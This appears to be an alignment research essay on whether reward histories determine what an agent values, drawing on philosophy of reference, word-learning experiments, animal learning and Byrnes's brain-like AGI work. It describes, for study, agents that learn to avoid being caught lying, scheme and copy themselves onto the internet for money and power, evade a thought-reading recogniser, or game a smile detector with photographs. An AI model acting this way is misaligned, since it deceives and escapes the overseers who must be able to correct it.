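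In 1981, Dretske tried to account for error by separating a learning period from what comes after. A teacher corrects a child until the child says "dog" only when there is a dog. The child's concept means whatever it carries information about during this period. If a fox at dusk later triggers the concept, the child has made a mistake, because the training tied the concept to dogs.

If we replace the teacher's corrections with rewards, the learning period becomes a reward history, so Dretske's proposal is the closest philosophical parallel to the idea that a finite list of rewards could determine what an agent values.

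One of Fodor's two objections is that nothing marks the end of the learning period, since people keep using words and being corrected all their lives. Engineers could create a sharp end by switching off an agent's updates, but it is unclear why the date they chose should determine what its concepts mean.

The more damaging objection concerns cases that never came up. Suppose no fox appeared during the lessons, but the child would have called a fox at dusk a dog. Then the child had learned to respond to both dogs and foxes at dusk, and the mistake never showed only because no fox happened to appear. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child. But that answer relies on what the teacher *would* have reinforced, so the actual lessons no longer fix the meaning by themselves.

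We can check how a reward learner's teacher would have responded in untried cases, because the programmers wrote down the rule. The smile detector would have given a reward for a stranger's smile, and for a good photograph of one. If untried cases help determine what the agent was taught, then the lesson was about smiling faces and pictures of them, not Ana's in particular.

The rewards a detector would give in untried cases probably don't settle what the agent values, though. Two identical agents could be placed in separate houses, one with a detector that responds to any smiling face and the other with a detector that responds only to Ana's. If nobody but Ana ever smiles at either camera, the agents receive the same rewards at the same moments and end up with the same parameters. They would then behave identically when faced with a stranger, at least until the next reward. If the untried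 rewards fixed their values, one agent would value smiling faces and the other only Ana's, but this difference would not show up in anything they did.

It seems better to say that the two detectors were teaching different lessons and that the agents learned the same thing from them. This is a problem for Dretske's proposal, because the actual history is the same in both houses and fits both lessons, so it cannot determine which later responses are mistakes. *Naturalizing Semantics* likewise argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to establish the possibility of misrepresentation.

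Fodor's alternative is *asymmetric dependency*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to his book *Psychosemantics* (1987). Foxes set off the concept "dog" only because dogs do, so the concept is about dogs. A child who stopped responding to dogs would also stop responding to foxes, whereas a child with better eyesight would stop responding to foxes but still respond to dogs. By the same test, variable 4071 is plausibly a concept of Ana, since her sister sets it off only by looking like her.

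Fodor's test gives a different result for the reward signal. The detector would still respond to strangers if it ignored Ana, and to Ana if it ignored strangers. Neither response depends on the other, so by that test the signal is about smiling faces generally. An agent could therefore have a concept of Ana while receiving rewards that were never about her in particular.

### The size principle

Devitt has since written that the qua problem is not really a philosophical one, though it may raise issues for psychology. Psychologists have studied a version of it for decades, because children who hear a new word have to work out how general it is.

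Someone points to Max, a Dalmatian, and calls him a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. The next three feps are also Dalmatians. All three meanings still fit, so a learner who could only rule meanings out, like the one Blythe and colleagues modelled, would have made no progress. Yet "Dalmatian" now seems by far the best guess. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explain in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that four feps picked at random were all Dalmatians.

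Their learner applies Bayes' rule to the possible meanings. If the examples are a random sample from the things the word applies to, and a meaning covers K things, then each example has a probability of 1/K. For n examples,

P(examples | meaning) = (1/K)ⁿ

as long as the meaning covers all of them, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*. In a town with 50 dogs, five of them Dalmatians, one example favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by ten to one, and three examples favour it by a thousand to one.

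The size principle is not enough on its own, because the smallest meaning that fits is always the bare list of examples. A learner who started with every possible meaning equally probable would apply the word only to Max and his three companions. Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this by giving almost all the prior probability to the categories in a tree of kinds, where Dalmatians fall under dogs and dogs under animals.

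They tested the account with a game in which a puppet called Mr Frog used made-up words. Participants saw either one or three examples of a word, then judged which other objects it applied to. The objects included animals, vegetables and vehicles. The table shows how often people extended the word to the middle level of generality, for example from a Dalmatian to a Labrador.

| Participants | One example | Three of the same narrow kind (three Dalmatians) | Three of different kinds (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt) |
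|---|---|---|---|
| 22 adults | 76% | 16% | 91% |
| 36 children aged 3 to 5, choosing freely | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| 36 other children of the same ages, asked about ten objects in turn | 40% | 6% | 75% |

Both adults and children applied the word more narrowly after three similar examples than after one. In the last group, terriers replaced the Dalmatians, which some children had found unusually interesting. The experimenter also named the single object three times, so every child heard the word equally often. The narrowing therefore depended on the number of different objects, not on how often the children heard the word.

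### When people do not narrow

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that the cause was visual comparison, since three Dalmatians side by side draw attention to their spots. When adults saw the three examples together, the usual result appeared, with 48 per cent choosing at the middle level after one example and 11 per cent after three. When the three examples appeared one after another for a second each, the effect reversed, with 31 per cent choosing at that level after one example and 53 per cent after three. Showing six examples in sequence did not restore the narrowing. This matters for rewards because Ana's mornings also come one at a time.

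Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 experiments of 50 people each and reproduced both results. The order of the trials made the difference. People narrowed strongly if they saw the single example before the set of three, whether the three appeared together or in sequence, but not if they saw the set of three first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people in the second group treated the later single example as a fourth member of the earlier set, and so had already narrowed. The explanation fits most of the data, but they call their account of the reversal highly speculative.

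Other experiments found little narrowing even without this complication. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell had adults learn words from several separate scenes. The adults preferred the meaning "dog" to "Dalmatian", and were no more likely to choose the narrower meaning after seeing five Dalmatians than after seeing three. In Wang and Trueswell (2019), *Spotting Dalmatians*, children had the same preference, although some reached the narrower meaning if they also heard "It's a kind of dog."

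Choe and Papafragou (2023) think that learners try to work out how specific the speaker means to be (*The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*). They taught adults that a red apple was a "mipen". When they then called a green apple a "kalmick", the adults no longer preferred the general meaning "apple" for "mipen". Showing a green apple without naming it did not have this effect.

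So people can apply the size principle, but only in some conditions. Lewis and Frank mention earlier experiments in which learners narrowed the concept only when an informative teacher had picked the examples. This fits both the formula, which assumes that the examples come from the concept, and Choe and Papafragou's view that learners reason about a speaker's intentions. A smile detector has no intentions, and it offers only one signal, with no second name to contrast with the first.

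### Three rewards from Ana

Suppose the agent has received three rewards, all when Ana smiled, and is considering whose smiles matter. It starts out strongly expecting a broad answer. The table shows how the size principle applies to three candidate answers.

| Whose smiles matter | Number of people | Before any reward | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 1 | 1% | 27% | 73% | 93% |
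| Her family's | 5 | 9% | 49% | 26% | 7% |
| Those of people I know | 100 | 90% | 24% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

The last column comes from multiplying each prior by (1/K)³, which gives

Ana: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Her family: 0.09 × 1/125 = 0.00072

People I know: 0.90 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0000009

and then dividing each result by the total, 0.0107209. A candidate that started at one per cent has reached 93 per cent without a single observation that contradicted either of the others.

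This calculation assumes that the rewarded people are a random sample of those whose smiles matter. But Ana smiled at the camera because she lives in the house, and nobody else had the chance to. If the agent knows this, all three candidates predict the rewards equally well, since each includes Ana. The likelihoods are all 1, so the probabilities stay at 1, 9 and 90 per cent however many mornings go by.

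Suppose an agent doesn't know which assumption is right and begins by giving them equal probability. Three rewards from Ana are certain if only Ana was ever there, but unlikely under random selection unless the concept is very narrow. The agent therefore attributes most of the coincidence to Ana being the only person there, and the probability that only her smiles matter rises from 1 per cent to about 2.

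The same three rewards can thus support 93, 2 or 1 per cent confidence in "Ana". The reasonable figure depends on how the rewarded cases came about, which a list of rewards does not record. Designers could easily mislead an agent by using Ana in every demonstration because she was the only volunteer. If the agent treated the demonstrations as carefully chosen examples, it would wrongly conclude that the designers meant her alone.

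Variety is a safer remedy because it works under either assumption. One reward from a neighbour rules out both "Ana" and "her family". To rule out "people I know", the designers would need a reward from a stranger. Without one, the size principle would penalise "all people", because each reward would favour a concept that covers 100 people over one that covers 8 billion by a factor of 80 million.

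Feedback from this detector can only widen the concept. If a visitor smiled at the camera and no reward followed, that would count against "people I know", but the detector gives a reward for everyone's smiles, so this won't happen unless it malfunctions. Correct feedback from it could therefore never show that only Ana mattered.

All of this assumes an agent that reasons about rewards as evidence, which the credit-assignment rule in Byrnes's account does not do. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner that only tracks correlations gains nothing from the coincidence, because the features of dogs accompany the word "fep" just as reliably as the features of Dalmatians. In the same way, if "Ana" and "person" are both active at every reward, the update does not strengthen the smaller concept more. A capable agent might still do the whole calculation in its world-model and reach a well-founded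 view about which people its designers had in mind but, as in Byrnes's cocaine example, that belief might do little to change its value function.

### Chicks and their companions

In *filial imprinting*, a young bird, such as a newly hatched chick, becomes attached to an object it sees early in life, usually its mother. The bird learns what the object looks like from exposure alone, so imprinting is not ordinary reward learning. It is still a useful comparison because a few encounters produce a lasting attachment, and researchers can test how specific that attachment is.

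*Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes how imprinting begins with an innate tendency to approach anything with the right arrangement of eyes and mouth. Chicks that have never seen another animal will approach a stuffed hen, but also a stuffed duck or polecat. Learning then ties the attachment to a particular object. The two processes seem to rely on different parts of the brain. Damage to one region of the forebrain abolished chicks' learned preference for a coloured box, but only partly removed their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl. Byrnes proposes a similar arrangement for people, with a crude innate detector and a separate learned concept.

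The learned part can be specific enough to distinguish one chick from another. In *Here I am, why don't you answer me*, Loconsole and Regolin (2022) raised female chicks in pairs and gave each a choice between its companion and a stranger of the same age and sex. Of 32 chicks, 26 went to the companion first, and on average they spent two minutes longer near it. Chicks raised with clear glass between them also spent more time near their companions.

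When Loconsole and Regolin then replaced the clear glass with one-way glass, so that a chick could see its companion but the companion could not see it or respond, the preference disappeared. Another group, which they tested twice, had no preference on the second day of life and preferred the stranger on the fourth. These chicks must have been able to tell the two apart, but they had not become attached to the one they knew. It is unclear why only the chicks with an earlier test came to prefer the stranger. Still, comparing the two kinds of glass shows that much the same visual experience can lead to different attachments, depending on whether the other animal responds.

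Other experiments in McCabe's review found attachments to something much more abstract. Ducklings that had imprinted on an object with two matching halves later preferred new objects whose halves matched, and those that had imprinted on mismatched halves preferred new objects with mismatched halves. The timing of exposure also affects what a chick groups together. Chicks that saw two objects alternate every few seconds later had more trouble learning to tell them apart than chicks that saw them alternate every half hour. The same process may help a chick treat the side and back views of its mother as views of one hen.

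A single history of exposure can therefore leave a bird with preferences for an individual, a type and an abstract pattern. Which of these researchers find depends on the choice they offer the bird. A chick that prefers its companion to a stranger may still prefer the stranger to an empty box. The chick may also be attached to anything that looks and behaves exactly like its companion, rather than to that individual. Loconsole and Regolin could not test this because they had no duplicate to offer. Similarly, if designers only let their agent choose between Ana and a stranger, they would learn which it ranked higher, but not whether the stranger mattered to it at all.

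## What could fix the concept besides reward

Two learners that receive identical rewards can end up valuing different things if they are built differently. So something outside the reward history may determine which concept a learner values. It might be the naturalness of some referents, correction by other people, the learner's wiring, what the reward code can detect in the learner's thoughts, or what engineers can read out of its world-model.

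### Which inputs can take the credit

A value-learner can attach value only to what it receives as input. If the part of a brain that predicts nausea receives input only from the taste system, it can learn to predict nausea only from tastes, whatever the animal was looking at when it fell ill.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, found evidence of such a restriction in rats. Each lick at a drinking spout gave the rat flavoured water and set off a light and a noise, so the two cues always arrived together. Some rats then became ill from X-rays or lithium chloride, and others received electric shocks. In separate tests of the two cues, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

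Each cue was more effective than the other in one of the conditions, so neither was simply easier to learn about. In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) saw the same pattern with the flavour and size of food pellets. Rats learned to avoid a flavour paired with illness and a size paired with shock, but not the reverse. Garcia and colleagues suggested that the signals from a cue and its consequence must converge somewhere in the brain before the animal can connect them.

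Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the famous 1966 experiment had no control groups. This matters because a shock briefly makes rats warier of lights and noises in general, and illness makes them warier of new tastes. The rats might have been jumpy without having learned anything about the cues. In 1981 Domjan and Van Miller gave their rats both a shock and an illness, a day apart, with only the first of the two following the cue. A single pairing was enough to produce these results:

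| Cue | Followed by illness | Followed by shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of saccharin | almost complete avoidance | no sign of learning |
| Flash of light | no sign of learning | almost complete avoidance |

Experience after birth does not seem to explain the restriction either. Domjan and colleagues found it in one-day-old rats, using the feel of smooth cardboard in place of the light because the pups' eyes had not opened. The bias is strong but not absolute, since other experimenters have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, though under very different conditions.

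Counting concepts as before shows how much a restriction like this can reduce the number that fit. Suppose a rat has had only two kinds of drink. One kind was sweet, bright and noisy, and made it ill. The other was none of these and did no harm. The three properties allow eight combinations and so 2⁸ = 256 concepts, of which 64 fit the rat's experience equally well. If the rat's wiring lets only sweetness reach the learner, there are four concepts and just one fits.

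But the wiring settled this only because the example contained a single taste. Suppose the sweet water is also slightly bitter, and the taste system detects the bitterness separately. Four concepts now fit: sweet, bitter, both together, and either one. The wiring also doesn't determine whether the taste variable stands for a sensation on the tongue or a kind of food, because the nausea arrives in the same way in both cases.

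Programmers can copy the rat's restriction wherever they know the wiring in advance. For example, they could connect a value-learner only to the microphone. This would not work for the agent's concept of people, because that concept forms during training, and nobody knows in advance where it will be.

### What a genome can specify

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) argues that evolution faced the same obstacle. The genome does not contain information about where in the brain a concept such as death will form, so it cannot encode a circuit that makes people afraid when they think about death. For the same reason, it cannot encode a detector for thoughts about family, status or cheating on a partner. It can encode a detector for cute faces, because signals from the retina arrive at a predictable place.

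Turner cites people born blind as evidence against the idea that concepts form in roughly the same place in everybody, where a circuit could find them. Their brains organise themselves very differently, so if caring about others depended on a circuit that looked for the concept of a person in its usual location, they should lack whatever the circuit provides. But they care about others like anyone else. Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent, and soon lowered it to 3. In 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, which lets engineers confine what a network learns from certain data to a region they choose. It is unclear whether brains do anything similar, but designers of artificial agents could.

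A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that a genome would not need to encode where a concept is located in the brain. It could store the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, connect to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. That neuron might not represent "tree", however, because ten pictures are another finite list of examples, and many other concepts fit them. The commenter accepted that the method gives no sharp boundary, but argued that evolution did not need one, since a person whose concept of death includes ghosts would still avoid lions.

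That is a fair point about evolution, since creatures needed only concepts that worked in the situations they met. Designers who worry about what an agent will do with new powers need its concepts to work in new situations too.

Another reply is that the genome can influence which concept gets the credit without finding it first. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes sketches how this might work when a gosling imprints on its mother. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly mother-like. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, it trains a separate predictor, with mainly visual input, to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. After that the predictor never changes. The gosling ends up following one particular goose, although its detector cannot tell that goose from others. Byrnes offers this as a plausible design and has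 not checked it closely against the research on birds.

In the sketch, a vague detector can produce a specific attachment because the extra detail comes from whatever was in front of the gosling. This is why goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes.

Attention can narrow the choice further, as in Byrnes's example of the punch that drives out thoughts of a television show before the brain updates. He proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that crude innate detectors can trigger this switch. When a spider runs across the floor, a detector forces attention onto what the eyes are seeing before the brain learns. The detector also responds to centipedes and misses a dangerous spider that keeps still, but it only has to be right often enough to put the right thoughts in place.

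An agent could have a similar reflex that turned its attention to the camera image whenever Ana smiled. The reward would then be unlikely to go to last night's chess problem, and less likely to go to the detector, which is not in the image. But Byrnes allows that a thought about what one sees can include its causes and likely consequences. The concepts "Ana", "the woman in the kitchen" and "a person" would still be active, because they all describe the image.

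### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A "behaviorist" reward, which depends only on behaviour and the state of the world, cannot penalize a lie that nobody detects. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that a preference for simple concepts would not solve this problem, because "don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught" first, since it is more directly connected to something the agent can observe, the other person's annoyance.

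The problem may then grow. *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes's introduction to these ideas, describes an agent that starts by breaking rules in small ways it could plausibly deny. These violations go unpunished and help it get what it wants, so it learns that breaking rules undetected is generally a good idea. Eventually it sends a copy of itself onto the internet to collect money and power.

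Byrnes contrasts this agent with himself. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens, so far away that no one would ever find out. He would refuse, and repeated offers would not teach him to accept. He explains that the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, as immediately as stubbing a toe. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that human social and moral drives depend on a rudimentary reading of the brain's own thoughts, which feeds into its reward function.

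On his hypothesis, the reading works as follows:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch report that a person is present.
2. While they do, a predictor learns which patterns in the world-model go with the presence of people.
3. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but continues to respond to thoughts about people.
4. Its response can trigger real rewards, which the value function learns from as it would from any others.

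The third step preserves concern for people who are out of sight. Suppose a predictor of this kind gives a signal of 1 when the agent thinks of Ana being happy. Ana goes away, and the agent thinks three times of her enjoying herself while the smile detector doesn't fire. With a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary updates would reduce the signal to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If learning stops in her absence, the signal stays at 1. The agent still receives a reward for believing that Ana is happy, so it has a reason to care whether she is.

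Besides adding examples, a recogniser of thoughts could respond to an intention to deceive, which behaviorist rewards miss unless someone detects the lie.

However, something must now determine what the recogniser responds to. The predictor in the second step learns from a finite number of encounters. If all of them were with Ana, it could have learned to respond to Ana, to people, or to anything with a face. Stopping its updates preserves whatever it has learned, even if it is wrong. Byrnes cares about aliens that have no faces and communicate by gurgling, but people with much the same innate equipment have cared about a narrower range of beings. A commenter on his essay objected that for most of history almost nobody minded slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day, and concluded that much of morality comes from culture. If so, copying the innate machinery would not by itself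 reproduce the breadth of concern that some people now have.

Rewarding thoughts also creates new ways to earn rewards. Byrnes suspects that people give themselves small doses of approval, perhaps 10,000 times a day, by imagining how they look to others. An agent rewarded for believing that Ana is happy might find it easier to adopt that belief than to make her happy. It might also learn to think in ways the recogniser doesn't detect. Byrnes called a February 2026 essay on training with such readings a "highly contingent" defence.

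Some rewards that depend on thoughts would not help. Byrnes believes that curiosity rewards, for example, make misalignment worse. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he writes that some part of the human reward function must make kindness seem good in itself, and that nobody knows how that part works.

### Reading the concept out of the world-model

Designers might avoid using rewards for the concept that matters most. In a plan Byrnes proposed in 2023, engineers select the concept themselves instead of relying on rewards to do it. They find the agent's concept of human flourishing, set its value very high by hand, and then limit later updates so that no other desire can compete with it.

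Suppose they want to find whatever the agent uses to represent Ana's happiness. They train a *readout*, a small program that takes the agent's internal variables as input and answers "Is Ana happy?" People supply the correct answers for a set of training cases. The readout might learn to report what the agent knows about Ana or what a person watching would believe.

| Case | What is true | What an observer would believe |
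|---|---|---|
| Ana laughs at a joke (labelled "happy") | happy | happy |
| Ana cries over a letter (labelled "unhappy") | unhappy | unhappy |
| Ana is miserable, but the agent plays old footage of her laughing | unhappy | happy |

Both readouts answer the labelled cases correctly, but they disagree about the third case, which is the kind where a readout would be useful. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, calls the problem of getting the first kind of readout *eliciting latent knowledge*.

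This is the same problem as with the reward history, with human labels in place of rewards and the readout in place of the value function. Designers could stage some deceptions by showing false footage to the people who label the cases, then correcting the labels. That would rule out a readout that reports what those people believed, but the corrected labels would still fit one that reports what the designers believe, since the designers know about the footage. If some labels are wrong, a readout that predicts belief fits them better than one that reports the truth, just as the sensor's output fit the rewards better than actual smiles did when the smile detector misfired.

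One advantage of the readout over the rewards is that it draws on the agent's internal workings, where two concepts that agree about every labelled case may be different mechanisms. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a way to use this. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. In the paper's example, scientists can see only two cells, A and B, each of which is on 0.1 per cent of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be on and B would be on exactly 100 steps later 0.0001 per cent of the time. This happens a hundred times as often.

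The scientists train a model to predict the two cells, then search inside it for an explanation of the excess. They find that a five-cell glider sometimes appears and usually nothing blocks its path from A to B. They can then check whether those events occurred in the model for a new case. If A and B turned on for some other reason, the case fails the check even though the readings are the same.

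Ana's smiles on the camera and her humming on the microphone also occur together more often than chance would predict. Her good mood explains this, and a photograph accompanied by a recording would produce the same readings in a different way. The direction of causation also helps separate Ana's happiness from the reward code's output, which Dretske's argument from several senses could not do because both accompanied every reward. That output does not cause her to smile or hum, so it cannot explain why the two occur together.

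The scientists still have to choose how much of the excess an explanation must cover. If they decide that, say, 99.9 per cent is enough, the explanation can leave out another pattern that might account for 0.01 per cent. The check may also be too strict. If the explanation included how gliders normally form, the check would reject a real glider fired from a "glider gun", a structure that produces one glider after another. It might also reject Ana's happiness if that came from a medicine invented after training. ARC hopes to solve this by looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, which would leave out how the glider formed, but does not know whether this will work.

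Research on language models has made such proposals less speculative. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a variable in one of the company's models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When they turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Unlike a list of rewards, an intervention like this can show that a variable influences behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. But it does not show what the variable represents. The bridge variable, like variable 4071, switched on for photographs, and we cannot tell from its activity alone whether it represents the bridge or depictions of it.

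Alex Mallen and colleagues tested readouts more directly in 2023. They trained language models to answer incorrectly whenever a question contained the name "Bob". A simple readout, trained on questions without Bob, could often recover the correct answer from the models' middle layers even when Bob's name made them answer incorrectly. So a model can represent the truth separately from its output. But a careful person would have believed the correct answers too, so the experiment could not distinguish a representation of truth from one of human belief.

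Even if engineers found the right variable, its meaning might change. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his 2023 plan because concepts are loose bundles of associations that change as an agent learns. He imagines an agent that values being helpful and is deciding whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Some associations with "helpful" favour doing so and others do not, and the concept doesn't determine which should prevail.

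He thinks people underestimate this difficulty because "flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and consult their own reactions. The concept seems easy to extend to new cases because people judge each one by their moral feelings. An agent that had the concept but none of those reactions would have to extend it some other way.

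The commenter who raised slavery doubts that the contrast is so sharp, since language models such as Claude already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. In reply to a similar objection, Byrnes says that these models learn from text full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the cases are less new than they look. He says the present day would have been truly new to an ancient Egyptian, and he expects a powerful agent to face changes at least as large.

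## When value is divided among several concepts

Several concepts are usually active when a reward arrives, and credit assignment can divide the credit among them. An agent may therefore value some combination of the sensor, smiles, Ana and people, whereas asking which of them it values assumes that it values just one.

### Four equal shares

The simplest value function that allows this adds up the weights of the active concepts. If x_i is how active concept i is and w_i is its weight, the value of a thought is

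V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

After each reward r, the *delta rule* applies the earlier credit-assignment update to every weight, in proportion to how active its concept is:

w_i ← w_i + α(r − V)x_i

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the weights for "sensor", "smile", "Ana" and "human" start at zero, all four concepts are active at strength 1 every morning, and every morning brings a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first morning adds 0.1 to each weight, so the prediction rises to 0.4. The second morning adds 0.06 and the third 0.036. After ten mornings the prediction is 0.994, and each weight is close to its final value of 1/4. (A learning rate of 0.5 would be too high with four active concepts, because the prediction would swing between 0 and 2 for ever.)

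Any four weights that add up to 1 would predict these mornings equally well, including a weight of 1 for Ana and 0 for the other three concepts. The rule gives each concept a weight of 0.25 because they all start with equal weights and always receive the same correction. If the agent had already valued Ana at 0.6, the rule would have divided only the remaining 0.4 equally among the four, leaving Ana with 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each.

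The division becomes visible when only some of the concepts are active.

| Thought | Active concepts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ana smiles at the camera | all four | 1 |
| A stranger smiles at the camera | sensor, smile, human | 0.75 |
| A photograph of a smile sets off the detector | sensor, smile | 0.5 |
| Ana frowns | Ana, human | 0.5 |
| A stranger frowns | human | 0.25 |

The table assumes that a photograph activates the agent's smile concept, even though nobody in the room is smiling. This agent is indifferent between the photograph and a frowning Ana. An agent that valued only smiles would much prefer the photograph, and one that valued only Ana would much prefer the frowning Ana.

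The shares need not be equal. Suppose the sensor concept is twice as active as the others, perhaps because the detector clicks loudly. The weights then settle at

w_i = x_i / (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²)

which is 2/7 for the sensor and 1/7 for each of the others. Since the sensor concept is active at strength 2, it carries 4/7 of the total value. Its extra activity counts twice, first in setting the weight and then in multiplying it. The photograph now scores 5/7 and the frowning Ana 2/7.

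### How further experience moves the shares

The four weights stay at a quarter each only while the concepts keep appearing together. Suppose the agent also sees Ana with a straight face, receives nothing, and treats this as a reward of 0. It had predicted 0.5, so the weights for "Ana" and "human" fall. The next smile raises all four weights, but the next straight face lowers only those two. The table shows where the weights end up if the agent keeps meeting each mixture of situations and all the concepts are equally active when present.

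| What the agent meets | Sensor | Smile | Ana | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana smiles at the camera (reward 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The same, and Ana with a straight face (0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these, and Ana smiling with her back to the camera (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana smiles at the camera (1), and a photograph for which the designers withhold the reward (0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

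Straight faces and turned backs occur in any household, and together they move all the value to the sensor. To get the result in the last row, the designers would have to override their own reward code, which gives reward for photographs. By default, then, value drifts toward the sensor, which is the wrong direction. The drift may be slower in a brain-like agent, because Byrnes's Steering Subsystem can leave the value function's estimate unchanged instead of correcting it to 0.

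### What the toy model leaves out

A real value function need not be a sum. A more flexible function could give 1 to the four concepts together and 0 to every other combination, and it would fit the year of mornings just as well. The score of 0.5 for a photograph comes as much from assuming that the values add as from the rewards.

The shares also depend on how finely the world-model divides things. Suppose the agent has separate concepts for the lens, the cable, the software and the number in memory, instead of a single "sensor" concept. If all seven concepts are equally active, the four electronic ones together carry 4/7 of the value, as much as the single loud sensor did. An agent that learned more about electronics before its rewards began would then give electronics a larger share.

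More seriously, the model rates a thought only by which concepts it contains. The thought of Ana falling downstairs activates "Ana" and "human" as much as the thought of her eating breakfast, so both thoughts score 0.5. To care about her wellbeing, the agent would also need to represent how well she is doing.

Finally, the model takes for granted what each concept stands for.

### Newton's "mass"

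Perhaps a concept can stand partly for one thing and partly for another. The American philosopher Hartry Field proposed this for scientific terms in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) gives the best-known example: Newtonian physicists' word "mass" *partially referred* to two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes, and did not determinately refer to either.

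One of these is rest mass, m₀, which a body has however fast it is moving. The other is relativistic mass, which is the body's momentum divided by its velocity. It grows with the body's speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, the two differ by five parts in a billion. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is two-thirds larger. Newtonians worked with bodies slow enough for the difference not to show, and their principles did not all favour the same quantity.

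| Newtonian claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball | true | true |

Field returns to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older case. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, and on the Earth's surface the two are almost exactly proportional. But a 10-kilogram stone on the Moon has twice the mass of a 5-kilogram stone on Earth and only about a third of the weight. Field holds that no fact settles whether the stone on the Moon is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. He is reluctant to say that the word referred to nothing, since then nobody before Newton would have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another. Nor does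 any third relation fit their usage better. But if one stone has both more mass and more weight than another, it is definitely heavier.

Timothy Williamson and other philosophers reject indeterminacy of this kind. They argue that a man is either rich or not rich, that either answer would be a fact, and so there must be a fact even in borderline cases where nobody could discover it. By the same reasoning, there would be a hidden fact about what "heavier" stood for. Field finds this unbelievable, and says these philosophers confuse questions nobody can answer with questions that have no factual answer. For example, the physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that no one could check whether certain distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to check.

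The example of mass is more open to dispute. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, argues that relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of an object, which would favour rest mass. Rowbottom (2022), in *Can Meaningless Statements Be Approximately True?*, notes that physicists disagree about whether relativistic mass is a useful idea, and lists seven notions of mass. If relativistic mass is not a serious candidate, Newtonians may have been talking about rest mass. If several of the seven notions are serious candidates, the example should include more than two. Neither objection applies to the example of "heavier".

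### Divided value and divided reference

Partial reference occurs when a single concept has several candidate referents and no fact determines which one it refers to. An agent that gives four concepts a weight of one quarter each is a different case, because each concept could refer to exactly one thing, and an engineer could read the weights from the agent's memory. The claim that a concept refers partially is more limited than Quine's claim that reference is indeterminate throughout a language.

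However, partial reference can lead to divided value. Imagine a young agent with one concept, "cheerful", which it applies to people who are smiling and feeling happy. It has never encountered either trait without the other. All the credit from its rewards goes to this concept, which ends up with a weight of 1. The agent later learns that people sometimes smile politely when they are miserable, and it replaces "cheerful" with "smiling" and "feeling happy". If the old concept partially referred to both, its reference does not determine which of the new ones should inherit the weight. An agent that gave half the weight to each would have divided values.

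The designers may regard "feeling happy" as the obvious successor to "cheerful" because it is what they wanted. But the agent's earlier use of "cheerful" might fit the other candidate equally well, just as Newtonian usage of "mass" fit both kinds of mass.

### When the agent can produce one concept alone

During the year of mornings, the division of value did not affect what the agent did, because the agent could not get any one of the four things without the others. The division begins to matter when the agent learns to use photographs.

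Suppose that the values of separate occasions add up, that getting a real smile from Ana takes ten minutes, and that holding up a photograph takes one. Under equal shares, the smile yields 0.1 of value per minute and the photograph 0.5. The agent spends its day holding up photographs, even though it values each real smile twice as much. With these times, it would choose photographs as long as "sensor" and "smile" together carried more than a tenth of the value. A small mistaken share can therefore control an agent's behaviour if it is easy enough to satisfy.

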